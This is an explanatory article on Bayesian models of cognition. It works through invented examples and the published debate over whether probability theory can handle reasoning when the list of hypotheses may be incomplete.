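# Bayesian models of cognition and reasoning when the set of alternatives is open

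## What is the difference between a closed and an open set of alternatives?

Bayesian models of cognition are mathematical models of how people reason when the evidence is inconclusive. They describe a person, or an idealised reasoner, as holding several hypotheses with different degrees of confidence and adjusting that confidence as evidence comes in. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists have applied them to word learning, causal learning, everyday prediction and many other topics. The models are named after Thomas Bayes, who, along with Pierre-Simon Laplace, treated probability as a degree of belief in the 18th century.

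Every Bayesian model of cognition starts from a list of hypotheses, but outside the laboratory people often do not have a complete list. A doctor may face a disease that nobody has yet described. A driver whose car will not start may check the battery and the fuel and never think of the immobiliser. Critics of the models doubt that probability theory can describe reasoning in such cases, and defenders have several replies. Both sides rely on a few ideas from probability, which a single invented example can introduce.

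### Credences and Bayes' rule

A noise wakes a householder at night. She thinks either the cat or the wind caused it, with probability 0.6 for the cat and 0.4 for the wind. These numbers are her *credences*, her degrees of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Her *hypothesis space*, the set of hypotheses to which she assigns probabilities, consists of these two explanations. She assumes that they are mutually exclusive, meaning at most one is true, and jointly exhaustive, meaning at least one is true. Exactly one is then true, so her credences must sum to 1.

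The best-known argument that credences in a claim and its negation have to add up to 1 is based on bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If she pays for bets in proportion to her credences, she will give $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 back and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

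The householder switches on the landing light, and the noise stops. To update her credences, she starts with her *prior* probabilities, the credences she held before this clue, which are 0.6 and 0.4. She also needs the *likelihood* for each hypothesis, the probability of the clue if that hypothesis were true. Suppose a prowling cat freezes half the time when a light comes on, and the wind happens to drop at that moment a quarter of the time. (Likelihoods need not sum to 1, since each assumes a different hypothesis.) She multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their sum to get her *posterior* probabilities, the credences she should hold after the clue.

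| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the clue | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Wind | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.40 | 1 |

In symbols this is Bayes' rule, where H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the upright bar reads "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is the overall probability of the clue. The householder calculated it by adding the products for every hypothesis on her list, 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. That step makes sense only if the list is complete, and the critics' main argument starts from this requirement.

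Bayes' rule relates probabilities held at one time. *Conditionalisation* is the further rule that a person who learns E and nothing else should adopt the result as her new credence. Suppose she divides the night into four possibilities: cat and the noise stops (0.30), cat and it goes on (0.30), wind and it stops (0.10), wind and it goes on (0.30). When the noise stops, she sets the two possibilities in which it goes on to zero and scales up the other two by a common factor until they sum to 1, so 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio stays three to one, because the clue is true in both and gives no reason to favour either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of the rule. Scaling also leaves a credence of zero at zero, however well that possibility fits the evidence.

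### When the list is closed and when it is open

Half an hour later, still awake, the householder remembers that raccoons live in the neighbourhood. A raccoon would also stop moving when the light came on. She made no mistake in her calculation, but she had not included a raccoon among the alternatives.

Her original list was a *closed set of alternatives*: she assumed that it contained every possibility, and so divided all her credence among its members. An *open set of alternatives* is one that may lack a relevant possibility, perhaps the true one. Whether a set is closed depends on how a reasoner or a modeller treats it, so the same two-item list can be closed for the householder and open for a neighbour who knows the local wildlife. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, she will pay $60 for a ticket on the cat and $40 for a ticket on the wind, and she gets her $100 back as long as one of them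 is to blame. But a neighbour who has just watched a raccoon climb onto the roof could sell her both tickets and keep the $100, even though her credences were coherent over the list she had.

Assuming that the set of alternatives is closed is often harmless. A European roulette wheel, for example, has 37 pockets, and the ball can't land in a thirty-eighth. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) recounts how Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the version of Bayesian decision theory that economists know best, described such situations. He called them "small worlds", in which a person can foresee every contingency and plan for it in advance. His example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. The egg is either good or rotten, and the cook knows what follows in each case. In a "grand world", the possible states or consequences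 are themselves in doubt, and a person has to deal with some contingencies as they arise. Savage knew that his matrix of options and states did not fit every decision.

The assumption that the alternatives include the correct one is easy to miss because it usually goes unstated. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains Bayes' rule with an example in which someone sees grey clouds on a summer morning and considers three hypotheses: a sunny day, rain, or a nearby forest fire. Rain is the most probable because it is both fairly common and a good fit to the clouds. The example leaves out other possible causes, such as volcanic ash. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe standard Bayesianism as implicitly assuming that the correct hypothesis is among those under consideration. Economists make the same assumption about decisions. Hammond (2026), in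 *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, observes that normative models usually place the decision-maker within a "complete and correctly specified decision model".

### Two ways for a list to grow

Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when someone comes to consider a possibility or distinction that she had not considered before. It differs from ordinary learning, as Pettigrew illustrates in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* with two cases about a friend, Jan. You classify Jan's politics as liberal, centrist or conservative, with credences of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. If you learn that Jan is not a conservative, conditionalisation gives you new credences of 3/5, 2/5 and 0. If instead you learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a leftist, you have four possibilities, and conditionalisation does not give a credence for any of them.

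The leftist and the raccoon are both cases of *expansion*, in which a person adds an alternative that lies outside her old set. The other kind of awareness growth is *refinement*, in which she splits an old alternative into finer ones. For example, the householder might realise that "the wind" could mean a window rattling in its frame or a draught moaning in the chimney. The two new hypotheses together are equivalent to the old one, so she can divide its credence of 0.4 between them. She has no credence left for the raccoon, because she had already assigned all of it to the cat and the wind. How she should revise her credences in either case is disputed in a separate literature.

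Expansion and refinement can both occur within one decision. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a tenant deciding whether to go on renting or to buy, who at first considers only whether the rent will go up. She expands her set of possibilities when it occurs to her that the landlord might sell the flat, in which case she couldn't rent it at any price. She then refines the set when she hears that interest rates may rise, which would matter if she bought, and divides each outcome of buying according to the interest rate. Steele and Stefánsson's formal test is whether any description of a possibility gets longer. A pure expansion adds possibilities without lengthening any description, whereas a refinement lengthens some, as when "buy, and the rent goes up" becomes "buy, and the rent goes up, and so does interest". If she had thought of the sale and the interest rate at the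 same moment, the growth in her set of possibilities would have been a mixture of the two.

The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. If the householder had meant only the rattling window by "the wind", then the chimney is a new alternative and she has expanded her list. Steele and Stefánsson make the same point about one of their own cases. Classifying an episode therefore requires knowing what the person had in mind beforehand, which she may not be able to say.

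de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, starts from a finer division. Her example is someone wondering whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. Thinking of short stories is "lateral" growth, which corresponds to the raccoon. Dividing the poems into verse and prose poems is "internal" growth, like the window and the chimney. Noticing that the book may be a paperback or a hardback is "orthogonal" growth, because it cuts across the whole list, as it would if the householder began to ask whether the noise came from upstairs or downstairs. De Canson goes on to argue that all three are refinements in the end. On her view the raccoon was never outside the householder's space; it was part of an unnamed remainder, "something other than the cat or the wind". Everything then depends on whether a person can sensibly give a credence to that remainder, which philosophers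 call a *catch-all hypothesis*.

### Being unsure and being unaware

"Uncertainty" can refer to three different states of mind. In the first, a person knows all the possibilities and how probable each one is, but not which is true. A roulette player, for example, knows that the chance of any given pocket is 1 in 37. In the second, the person has the full list of possibilities but no good basis for the probabilities. Bradley and Drechsler contrast a person about to toss a coin of unknown bias with one who has tossed it 1,000 times and satisfied herself that it is fair. Only the person who has tested it can confidently say that the probability of heads is one-half. A householder who moved in yesterday, and has no idea how often this cat or this wind makes a noise, is like the person with the untested coin. Economists usually call the first state *risk*. Some call the second *ambiguity*, and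 others, following Frank Knight, call it simply *uncertainty*.

*Unawareness* is the state of not having a possibility in mind at all. Schipper's (2014) introduction to the economic work on the subject, *Unawareness*, defines it as a lack of conception, whereas the other two states involve a lack of information. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson suggests that unawareness is likely in the case of solar geo-engineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, because there are plausibly states of the world and outcomes that bear on the decision and that nobody has yet considered.

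Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a probability of zero, as Schipper shows. An event is null for someone if nothing that would happen under it affects her choices. A householder who is certain that there are no raccoons treats "it is a raccoon" as null, but not "it is not a raccoon", since she is sure of it. For a householder who has never thought of raccoons, both events are null, because the distinction between them plays no part in her choices.

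People can know in a general way that there are things they have not thought of, but, as Schipper points out, they cannot know that they are unaware of some particular thing. The householder may suspect that her list is incomplete, which is a doubt about what could be the case, separate from her doubt about what is the case. But she cannot suspect that she has overlooked raccoons without thinking of raccoons. For the same reason, a psychologist who asks for her credence in a raccoon makes her aware of the possibility.

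Unawareness also varies in depth. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A momentary lapse therefore counts as unawareness, as when the householder has seen raccoons on the bins every week for years but does not think of them tonight. In deeper cases, people lack the concept. Early industrialists could not have considered global warming from greenhouse gases because the science of their day did not include the idea.

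Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, reserves "unawareness" for being unable to entertain a possibility. He separates this from three other things that writers have meant by the word, which are not consciously attending to a possibility, not having considered it in one's reasoning, and not being able to derive it within a given time. His example is a man from an isolated tribe who has no concept of a kangaroo. This man neither believes nor disbelieves that kangaroos live as far north as Cape York, and he has not suspended judgement either, since that would require him to entertain the thought. In Elliott's sense, the householder was aware of raccoons all along. The wider sense, which also covers possibilities a person fails to consider, is more useful for studying reasoning, because her calculation gives the same result whether she forgot about raccoons or had never heard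 of them. But a scratch on the roof tiles may be enough to remind her of raccoons, whereas someone without the concept has to acquire it first.

The term *closed-world reasoning* is easily confused with having a closed set of alternatives. It refers to a method of inference in which a person treats whatever is neither stated nor derivable as false for the time being. Nobody has mentioned a house guest, so the householder reasons as though there were none, and she drops the assumption when she finds a note saying that her brother has borrowed the spare key. She can reason this way without believing that her list of possibilities is complete, so a person whose set of alternatives is open can use the method too.

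## How do cognitive scientists use Bayesian models?

Any plausible numbers would do in the example of the householder and the noise. But a psychologist who wants to explain how real people reason has to choose the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods, and defend those choices. Critics of Bayesian models think psychologists have far too much freedom in making them.

### Rational analysis

Most modellers follow *rational analysis*, a method that the psychologist John Anderson developed around 1990. They begin with the problem a person has to solve, for example guessing how long a man will live from his age today. They list the hypotheses, which here are all the ages at which he might die, and give each one a prior and a likelihood. Bayes' rule then gives the credences that an ideal reasoner would hold. A choice rule turns those credences into an answer, such as the most probable hypothesis or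 the median of the distribution. Finally, the modellers give people the same problem and compare their answers with the ideal one.

This procedure doesn't describe how people arrive at their answers. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, used the term *computational level* for an account of what problem a mind solves and why, and *algorithmic level* for an account of the steps it takes to solve it. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, borrow Marr's comparison with flight. A physicist can use aerodynamics to explain why a bird stays up without knowing anything about its muscles, a biologist can study the muscles and bones, and both accounts can be true.

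### The number game

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum applied the method to a guessing game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts or rejects each number up to 100 according to a simple rule. The player sees a few numbers, picked at random from those the program accepts, and judges which others it would accept. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the obvious rule is "powers of two", but "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" also fit all four.

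Eight people played, and rated the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged with the examples. After seeing one example, 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, though 8 a little higher than 9 and 17 a little higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, their ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, the ratings fell with distance from the examples and dropped below one half about two or three numbers beyond the largest or smallest example. Many psychologists at the time explained such results with two separate mental systems, one that applies rules and one that judges similarity. Tenenbaum wanted one calculation to produce both patterns.

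His hypothesis space contains 5,083 sets of numbers. Of these, 5,050 are intervals, such as the numbers from 10 to 20, and 33 are arithmetical sets, such as the odd numbers, the squares, the primes, the multiples of 3 or the numbers ending in 7. He divided half of the prior probability equally among the arithmetical sets and the other half among the intervals, giving more to medium-sized intervals.

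The likelihoods follow from the random choice of examples. Up to 100 there are six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. If the rule is "powers of two", each example had a 1 in 6 chance of coming up, and the four together have a probability of (1/6)⁴. If the rule is "even numbers", the probability is (1/50)⁴. The ratio is

(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800 to 1

in favour of "powers of two". Put another way, if the program accepted all even numbers, four random picks would all turn out to be powers of two only about once in 4,800 games. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*: among hypotheses that fit the examples, a smaller set makes them more probable, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. After 16 alone, the ratio is only about 8 to 1. Since the two rules have the same prior, the ratio of 4,800 to 1 carries over to the posterior probabilities.

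To predict whether the program accepts a new number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain that number. After one example, many hypotheses still have substantial probability, so the predictions are spread out. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, a single hypothesis has nearly all the probability, so the prediction for each number is close to 1 or close to 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the probability is divided among many overlapping intervals of similar size, so the predictions fall gradually as numbers get farther from the examples.

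The model's predictions matched the ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Tenenbaum removed the size principle, R² fell to 0.74. When he kept the size principle but used only the smallest hypothesis that fit the examples, it fell to 0.47. The study was small and the priors had two adjustable numbers, but a word-learning experiment gave the same pattern. Participants saw one or three objects with a made-up name ("Here are three blickets") and picked out the other blickets from 24 objects. After one example they generalised by degrees of similarity, and after three Dalmatians they mostly chose Dalmatians. The model reached 0.98 in that experiment.

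These results depend a good deal on the choice of hypotheses. The rule "powers of two, except 4 and 32" covers exactly the four numbers that the player saw, so the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Tenenbaum mentions a rule of this kind as logically possible but psychologically implausible, and his model leaves it out because he did not put it on the list. He had some independent grounds for his list, since earlier analyses of how similar people find the digits 0 to 9 had turned up the same two types of set, arithmetical families and runs of neighbouring numbers. But the model cannot generate a hypothesis that is not on the list.

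### Everyday predictions

In the number game, the priors reflect Tenenbaum's judgement of what people find natural. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, took most of their priors from public records instead. They asked 350 undergraduates to make quick guesses about everyday quantities, such as how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $10 million so far, or how long an 18-year-old man would live. Each student answered five questions on different topics, and the starting values, such as the film's earnings or the man's age, varied between students.

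The hypotheses are all the possible totals. For the likelihood, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that a chance meeting with a man is no more probable at one age than at another, as long as he lives to reach both. If he will live to 80, the chance of meeting him at any given age is 1 in 80, and if he will live to 40, it is 1 in 40. This is the size principle applied to a span of years instead of a set of numbers. The priors came from sources such as mortality tables, the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems. The model's answer is the median of the posterior distribution, the value that the true total is equally likely to be above or below.

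The shape of the prior determines what a good guess looks like. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so the best guess for a man of 18 or 39 is about 75, and for a man of 96 it is only a little more than 96. Film takings follow a *power law*, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. The prior probability of a total T is then proportional to 1/T^γ, where γ is a constant. For a film that has taken t so far, Bayes' rule gives

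P(total greater than x) = (t/x)^γ

Setting this to one half gives x = 2^(1/γ) × t, so the predicted total x is always the same multiple of the takings so far, t. For the real film data the multiple is about 1.5, so a film that has made $40 million should make about $60 million in total, and one that has made $6 million should make about $9 million. The same rule would give absurd predictions for human lifespans, such as that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and a 75-year-old man at 112.

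| Quantity | Ideal guess | Students' median guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Life spans, film running times | Near the average at first, later just above the present value | Matched |
| Film takings, lengths of poems | A fixed multiple of the present value | Matched |
| Terms in the US House of Representatives | The present value plus a fixed number of years | Matched |
| Baking times of cakes | No simple rule | Close |
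| Reigns of pharaohs | The present value plus a fixed number of years | Right pattern, slightly too high |
| Time on hold on the telephone | Unknown, because experts disagree about the true distribution | Used to infer the prior |
| Lengths of marriages | Not calculated | Left out of the analysis |

For the quantities that matched, Griffiths and Tenenbaum adjusted nothing to fit the students' answers. People who ignored priors or used one rule for everything could not have produced such different patterns for films and life spans.

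Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh's reign lasted, and the median answer was 30 years. A prior with that median predicts that a reign in progress will last about 12 more years, while a prior based on the historical record predicts about 6. The students' guesses fit the 30-year prior well. Griffiths and Tenenbaum switched to it after seeing that the historical prior fit poorly, but they had a separate measurement to justify the change. For time on hold, they had no separate measurement and picked the prior that best fit the answers, so the close fit is no evidence for the model. That prior predicts a total wait a third longer than the wait so far. For marriages, 52% of the students answered "forever", which the analysis of medians could not handle.

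In every case Griffiths and Tenenbaum analysed, the hypotheses are numbers, and the right number is guaranteed to be among them. The study therefore tests how well people weigh the alternatives on a complete list, but not what they do when the right alternative is missing.

### What a good fit shows

If a Bayesian model matches how people respond, this might mean that the modeller has correctly described the problem people are solving, that their minds carry out something like the model's calculation, or that they reason as well as anyone could. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

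Griffiths and colleagues mostly claim the first. They treat a Bayesian model as a hypothesis about the problem people face and the assumptions they bring to it. If the ideal solution resembles what people do, they may do it because it solves the problem well, just as aerodynamics helps explain the shape of a wing.

Cognitive scientists who use Bayesian models do not infer that people multiply priors by likelihoods. Humans have several hundred kinds of smell receptor and can recognise thousands of odours. No brain could do an exact calculation over all of these, so it must approximate the answer with a process that needs less computation. For instance, someone who compares a film with a few she remembers can behave as though she had a prior over how much films earn. Other psychologists think she might mentally sample a handful of possibilities.

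In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) find it hard to reconcile the claim that Bayesian models only describe the problem with what Bayesian researchers have written elsewhere. They point to titles containing the word "optimal" and to a 2011 article by Tenenbaum and colleagues about extending Bayesian models to the levels of algorithm and brain. Bowers and Davis suspect that far fewer people would have found the models exciting if the modellers had claimed only to describe the problem. They also doubt that such a description adds much, because non-Bayesian models of mental processes already explain how people use past experience.

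It is also unclear whether the data describe how individuals reason. The predictions in the 2006 study matched the medians of groups, and a group can be accurate even when its members are not. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, conjectured that averaging accounted for most of the accuracy, and built simple approximations to the Bayesian model to test this. If they are right, a student who could recall only a few films would guess poorly even though the group's median was accurate.

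Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, see a deeper conflict between group data and the claim that people are rational. Suppose that a model gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Every participant who holds those credences and wants to be right should choose the third hypothesis. Psychologists usually find instead that about 30%, 30% and 40% of participants choose the respective hypotheses, and they count this as support for the model. In one study, children heard a story about a deer that got itchy spots every morning after two possible causes, one of which recurred every day. The recurring cause was physical in one version and "feeling scared" in the other. The researchers compared the proportion of children who chose each cause with the probability that the model assigned to it for a single child. Eberhardt and Danks interpret such results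 as showing that the group as a whole, but not the individual children, behaves like a rational Bayesian.

One can defend the model by assuming that each child picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to her credences. But this extra assumption abandons the standard account of rational choice. Eberhardt and Danks also note that a Bayesian model with a limited hypothesis space is not necessarily rational unless limits on memory or computation justify leaving out the other hypotheses.

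### Do modellers pick whatever fits?

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, complained that modellers seldom measure the environments they make assumptions about or compare several Bayesian models of the same task. They considered Bayes' rule trivial and argued that the substance of a model comes from assumptions such as its set of hypotheses. In their view, modellers often fail to make clear which of those assumptions they mean as psychology and which they made for convenience.

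In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis went further, arguing that a modeller can change the priors, the likelihoods or the value people attach to each outcome until almost any behaviour comes out as nearly optimal. One of their examples is a model of reading in which the prior for each word was its frequency. Its inventor remarked that the prior could include other factors, such as the age at which people learn the word. Another model, of how people see motion, fitted the data only after its designers added a function to convert actual contrast into perceived contrast. Bowers and Davis were less worried about incomplete lists of hypotheses. They granted that in practice modellers may be unable to guarantee that their hypotheses cover every possibility, but thought this often harmless, because the question is usually which listed hypothesis explains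 the evidence better. For example, the householder's ratio of three to one between cat and wind holds whether or not she thinks of raccoons.

Griffiths and colleagues answered that Bowers and Davis had confused a framework with the models built in it. Evidence can refute a particular Bayesian model, they said, but it can't refute the Bayesian approach, just as no single experiment could refute the germ theory of disease. They argued that rival approaches are just as adjustable and less open about it. Designers of neural-network models of reading, for example, commonly make the strength of a word depend on the logarithm of its frequency only because this fits the data. Bowers and Davis replied that they had never called Bayesian models more flexible than the others. They wanted modellers to test Bayesian models against serious competitors, and said that this rarely happened. The two groups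 even disagreed over whether one 2009 study was a fair comparison with simpler rules or a contest with a straw man.

Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, answers part of the objection by distinguishing flexibility from vagueness. Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories has a parameter c that sets how readily it starts a new category. After three objects, the prior probability that the next one belongs to a new category is 25% if c is 0.5, and under 4% if c is 0.9. The model is therefore very flexible, but its predictions are definite once c is fixed. Other researchers have tested it across a range of values and found that competing models do better. Hahn also points to models with no adjustable parameters. In one experiment, participants judged where a body lay from the reports of unreliable witnesses, and the priors came from the task itself. Flexibility is therefore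 a fault of some Bayesian models, not of Bayes' rule. Readers of any one study still have to find out where its assumptions came from.

The most concrete criticism came from the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (not the Davis who wrote with Bowers), who published it in 2013 and defended it in 2015 in *Still searching for principles*. They criticised, among other things, the question about poems in the everyday-predictions study. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had told students that a friend's favourite line was line 2, 5, 12, 32 or 67 of a poem, and asked how long the poem was. Their graph of total length shows the students' guesses nearly matching the model's. But part of that length is already known, since a poem with a 67th line has at least 67 lines. Marcus and Davis plotted only the number of lines still to come, which is the part that needs predicting. The model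 still had some predictive value, but the gaps between its predictions and the students' guesses were now plain.

Marcus and Davis's larger objection was to the likelihood, which treats a favourite line as equally likely to fall anywhere in a poem. In an online collection of favourite passages, they found that people generally choose the first or last line, and the last about twice as often. So someone who learns that line 12 is the favourite should suspect that the poem ends there. A model that uses the real distribution of favourite lines makes very different predictions, which do not match the students' guesses. Film takings have a similar problem. Blockbusters earn much of their money early (*The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in three days), so a film that is now showing has probably earned most of its total, and a guess of one and a half times its takings so far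 is too high.

A year earlier, Griffiths and colleagues had defended the 2006 study on the ground that its priors came from measurements. That is a fair defence of the priors, but not of the likelihood, which was not measured. The students may have assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem, in which case the model describes their reasoning well but their assumption was wrong. Or they may have reasoned in some other way that happened to give similar numbers. Either way, the re-analysis weakens the claim that their predictions were optimal more than it weakens the finding that people expect life spans and film takings to follow different patterns.

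Marcus and Davis also accused modellers of picking favourable tasks. In one study, people judged whether a tower of blocks would fall, and their answers agreed with a model that combined Newton's laws with slightly blurred vision. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which involves the same physics. The model predicted that people would always answer correctly, but children and many adults get it wrong, often because they count the weights and ignore their distance from the pivot.

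### The replies, and the dispute since

Marcus and Davis had also criticised Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's model of how people work out which object a speaker means. A participant sees three objects and hears the word "blue". Two of the objects are blue, and one of the blue objects is a circle. The model assumes that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so someone who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. Marcus and Davis pointed out that a speaker who always used the most specific word would never call the blue circle "blue", and that the model fits the data much worse with this rule.

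Frank responded on his blog, Babies Learning Language, in *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014). He wrote that the model had no numerical parameters fitted to the data, that he and his colleagues had already used the same choice rule in 2009 with a separate, large data set, and that direct replications had given very similar results. He thought the accusation of tinkering was essentially a request to test the model on more tasks. *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015) was the formal reply, written with Griffiths, Tenenbaum and the designers of the tower experiment.

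Marcus and Davis accepted that this family of models had used its choice rule consistently, but they showed that the rule changed from one family to another. The tower model takes the most probable answer, and the everyday-predictions model takes the median. In a model of how infants reason about squeaky toys, the infants choose in proportion to probability. Two studies by overlapping teams used different rules for nearly the same task, in which people predict the path of a bouncing ball.

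The squeaky-toy model also raises the question of which hypotheses to include. Its designers assumed that the infants were deciding between four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 that seemed about equally plausible beforehand, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could have built with equal justification. Frank gave a good answer about his own model, but it does not address this case. A theorist can easily fix a choice rule in advance, but nobody has a comparable rule for deciding which hypotheses an infant has in mind.

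The two sides have moved closer on optimality. Goodman and colleagues wrote that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", meaning that a model can be ideal relative to its assumptions without being the only ideal model. Marcus and Davis thought this sidestepped the problem. Frank (2013) had already observed that attitudes to optimality claims varied widely among modellers, and that many had changed their minds as they turned to the processes behind people's answers. In *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015), on the blog Babies Learning Language, he welcomed a proposal by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers to drop the claim of optimality and use Bayesian models to describe what people believe and how they revise it. A modeller who does this no longer needs to show that the students were right about poems, but still needs independent evidence of what they assumed.

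As of 2026, cognitive scientists have no agreed procedure for choosing a model's hypotheses. In some recent experiments, including some about tug-of-war matches, a language model writes the hypotheses and probabilities that a psychologist used to write by hand. Frank and Goodman published a review, *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, in 2025. Researchers who run the same program on every task have less opportunity to adjust each model to its data, although they can still adjust the program.

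## Why is probability said to need a closed set of alternatives?

Critics of Bayesian models think that leaving out a hypothesis is a more serious problem than an oversight the modeller can correct later. Roughly, they argue that a person can have a probability only for the possibilities in her hypothesis space. Those probabilities add up to 1, which leaves none for any other possibility, and conditionalisation never gives probability to something that had none. So a person who follows the rules can never come to believe in a possibility that was missing at the start, though people often do.

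Parts of this argument are plain mathematics. Other parts depend on how a person uses the mathematics, and a defender can resist them.

### Domains, and why probabilities add up to 1

A probability function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each proposition in a set called its *domain*. The householder's function assigned a number to "the cat, and the noise stops" but none, not even 0, to "a raccoon", which was outside its domain.

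A probability function needs a fixed domain, as every function does. But as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, a person who changes her mind replaces one probability function with another, and the two need not share a domain. Standard Bayesianism has only one rule for making the replacement, conditionalisation, which removes possibilities but never adds them. Scientists seldom notice this limitation, because they usually apply Bayesian methods to a few models of one well-defined system. Philosophers often write as though the domain covered every thinkable thought. If conditionalisation is to account for all later changes of mind, the domain must be that large, and include theories that nobody has invented yet.

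Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, gives an example of a list of alternatives whose probabilities must add up to 1. A factory makes 6,000 can openers a day, 5,000 on a new machine and 1,000 on an old one. One per cent of the new machine's can openers are defective, and 3% of the old machine's. That makes 50 defective can openers from the new machine and 30 from the old, so a defective one has a probability of 50/80, or 5/8, of coming from the new machine. The list is complete because the factory has only two machines. Salmon contrasts this with the 19th-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. The two theories excluded each other, but nobody could be sure that either was true, so a physicist should not have divided all her credence between them.

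Probability theory doesn't force anyone to make the mistake of treating the alternatives they have named as the only ones. The betting argument that probabilities must add up to 1 applies to a claim and its negation, and the negation of "it was the cat" is "it was not the cat", which is a weaker claim than "it was the wind". The householder could have given 0.5 to the cat and 0.3 to the wind, and kept 0.2 for the possibility that it was neither.

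### The food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example where this matters. A food safety inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legal precautions against food poisoning. She visits anonymously, orders five dishes and uses test strips to check each one for a harmful strain of *Salmonella*. She assumes that the strips are always right, and that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes the precautions and 20% in one that doesn't. Before the test, she considers the two kinds of kitchen equally probable. All five dishes test positive.

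| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of five positives | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 0.5 | 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dirty kitchen | 0.5 | 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999997 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |

By this calculation, the inspector should be over three million times as confident that the kitchen is dirty as that it is clean. But even a dirty kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits. It occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would turn positive whatever was on the plate.

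She cannot put this idea into her calculation. If she says it had a probability of zero, because the two kitchens already had all her credence, Bayes' rule gives 0 × 1 ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻⁴) = 0, even though contaminated strips would make five positives certain. Fifty more positives would leave the probability at zero. If she says she had no probability for it at all, she has no prior to multiply and gets no posterior. Wenmackers and Romeijn grant that "undefined" is the more natural description of the probability when someone has never thought of a hypothesis. But if a philosopher describes the inspector using a larger domain that includes contaminated strips, their probability is zero, because she gave all her credence to the two kitchens.

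The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths, which he called Cromwell's rule. This is good advice about possibilities that a person has considered and is tempted to dismiss, but the inspector had never considered contaminated strips. She could have followed the rule for every hypothesis she had in mind and still had no probability for that one.

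A further difficulty lies in the denominator of Bayes' rule, the total probability of the evidence. Written out in full, it is

P(E) = P(clean) × P(E | clean) + P(dirty) × P(E | dirty) + P(neither) × P(E | neither)

The inspector left out the last term. Suppose she had reserved 1% of the probability for explanations she hadn't thought of and split the other 99% equally between the two kitchens. If five positives were practically impossible under those other explanations, she would still be almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. If five positives were certain under them, P(E) would rise from 0.00016 to about 0.01, and the probability of a dirty kitchen would drop to 1.6%. To work out where the probability lies between 1.6% and near certainty, she would have to say how probable five positives are under explanations she hasn't thought of.

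This seems to be the strongest part of the critics' argument, because it applies even to a careful person who admits that her list may be incomplete. If she reserves 1% of her probability for alternatives she hasn't listed, she still has no answer, not even an approximate one.

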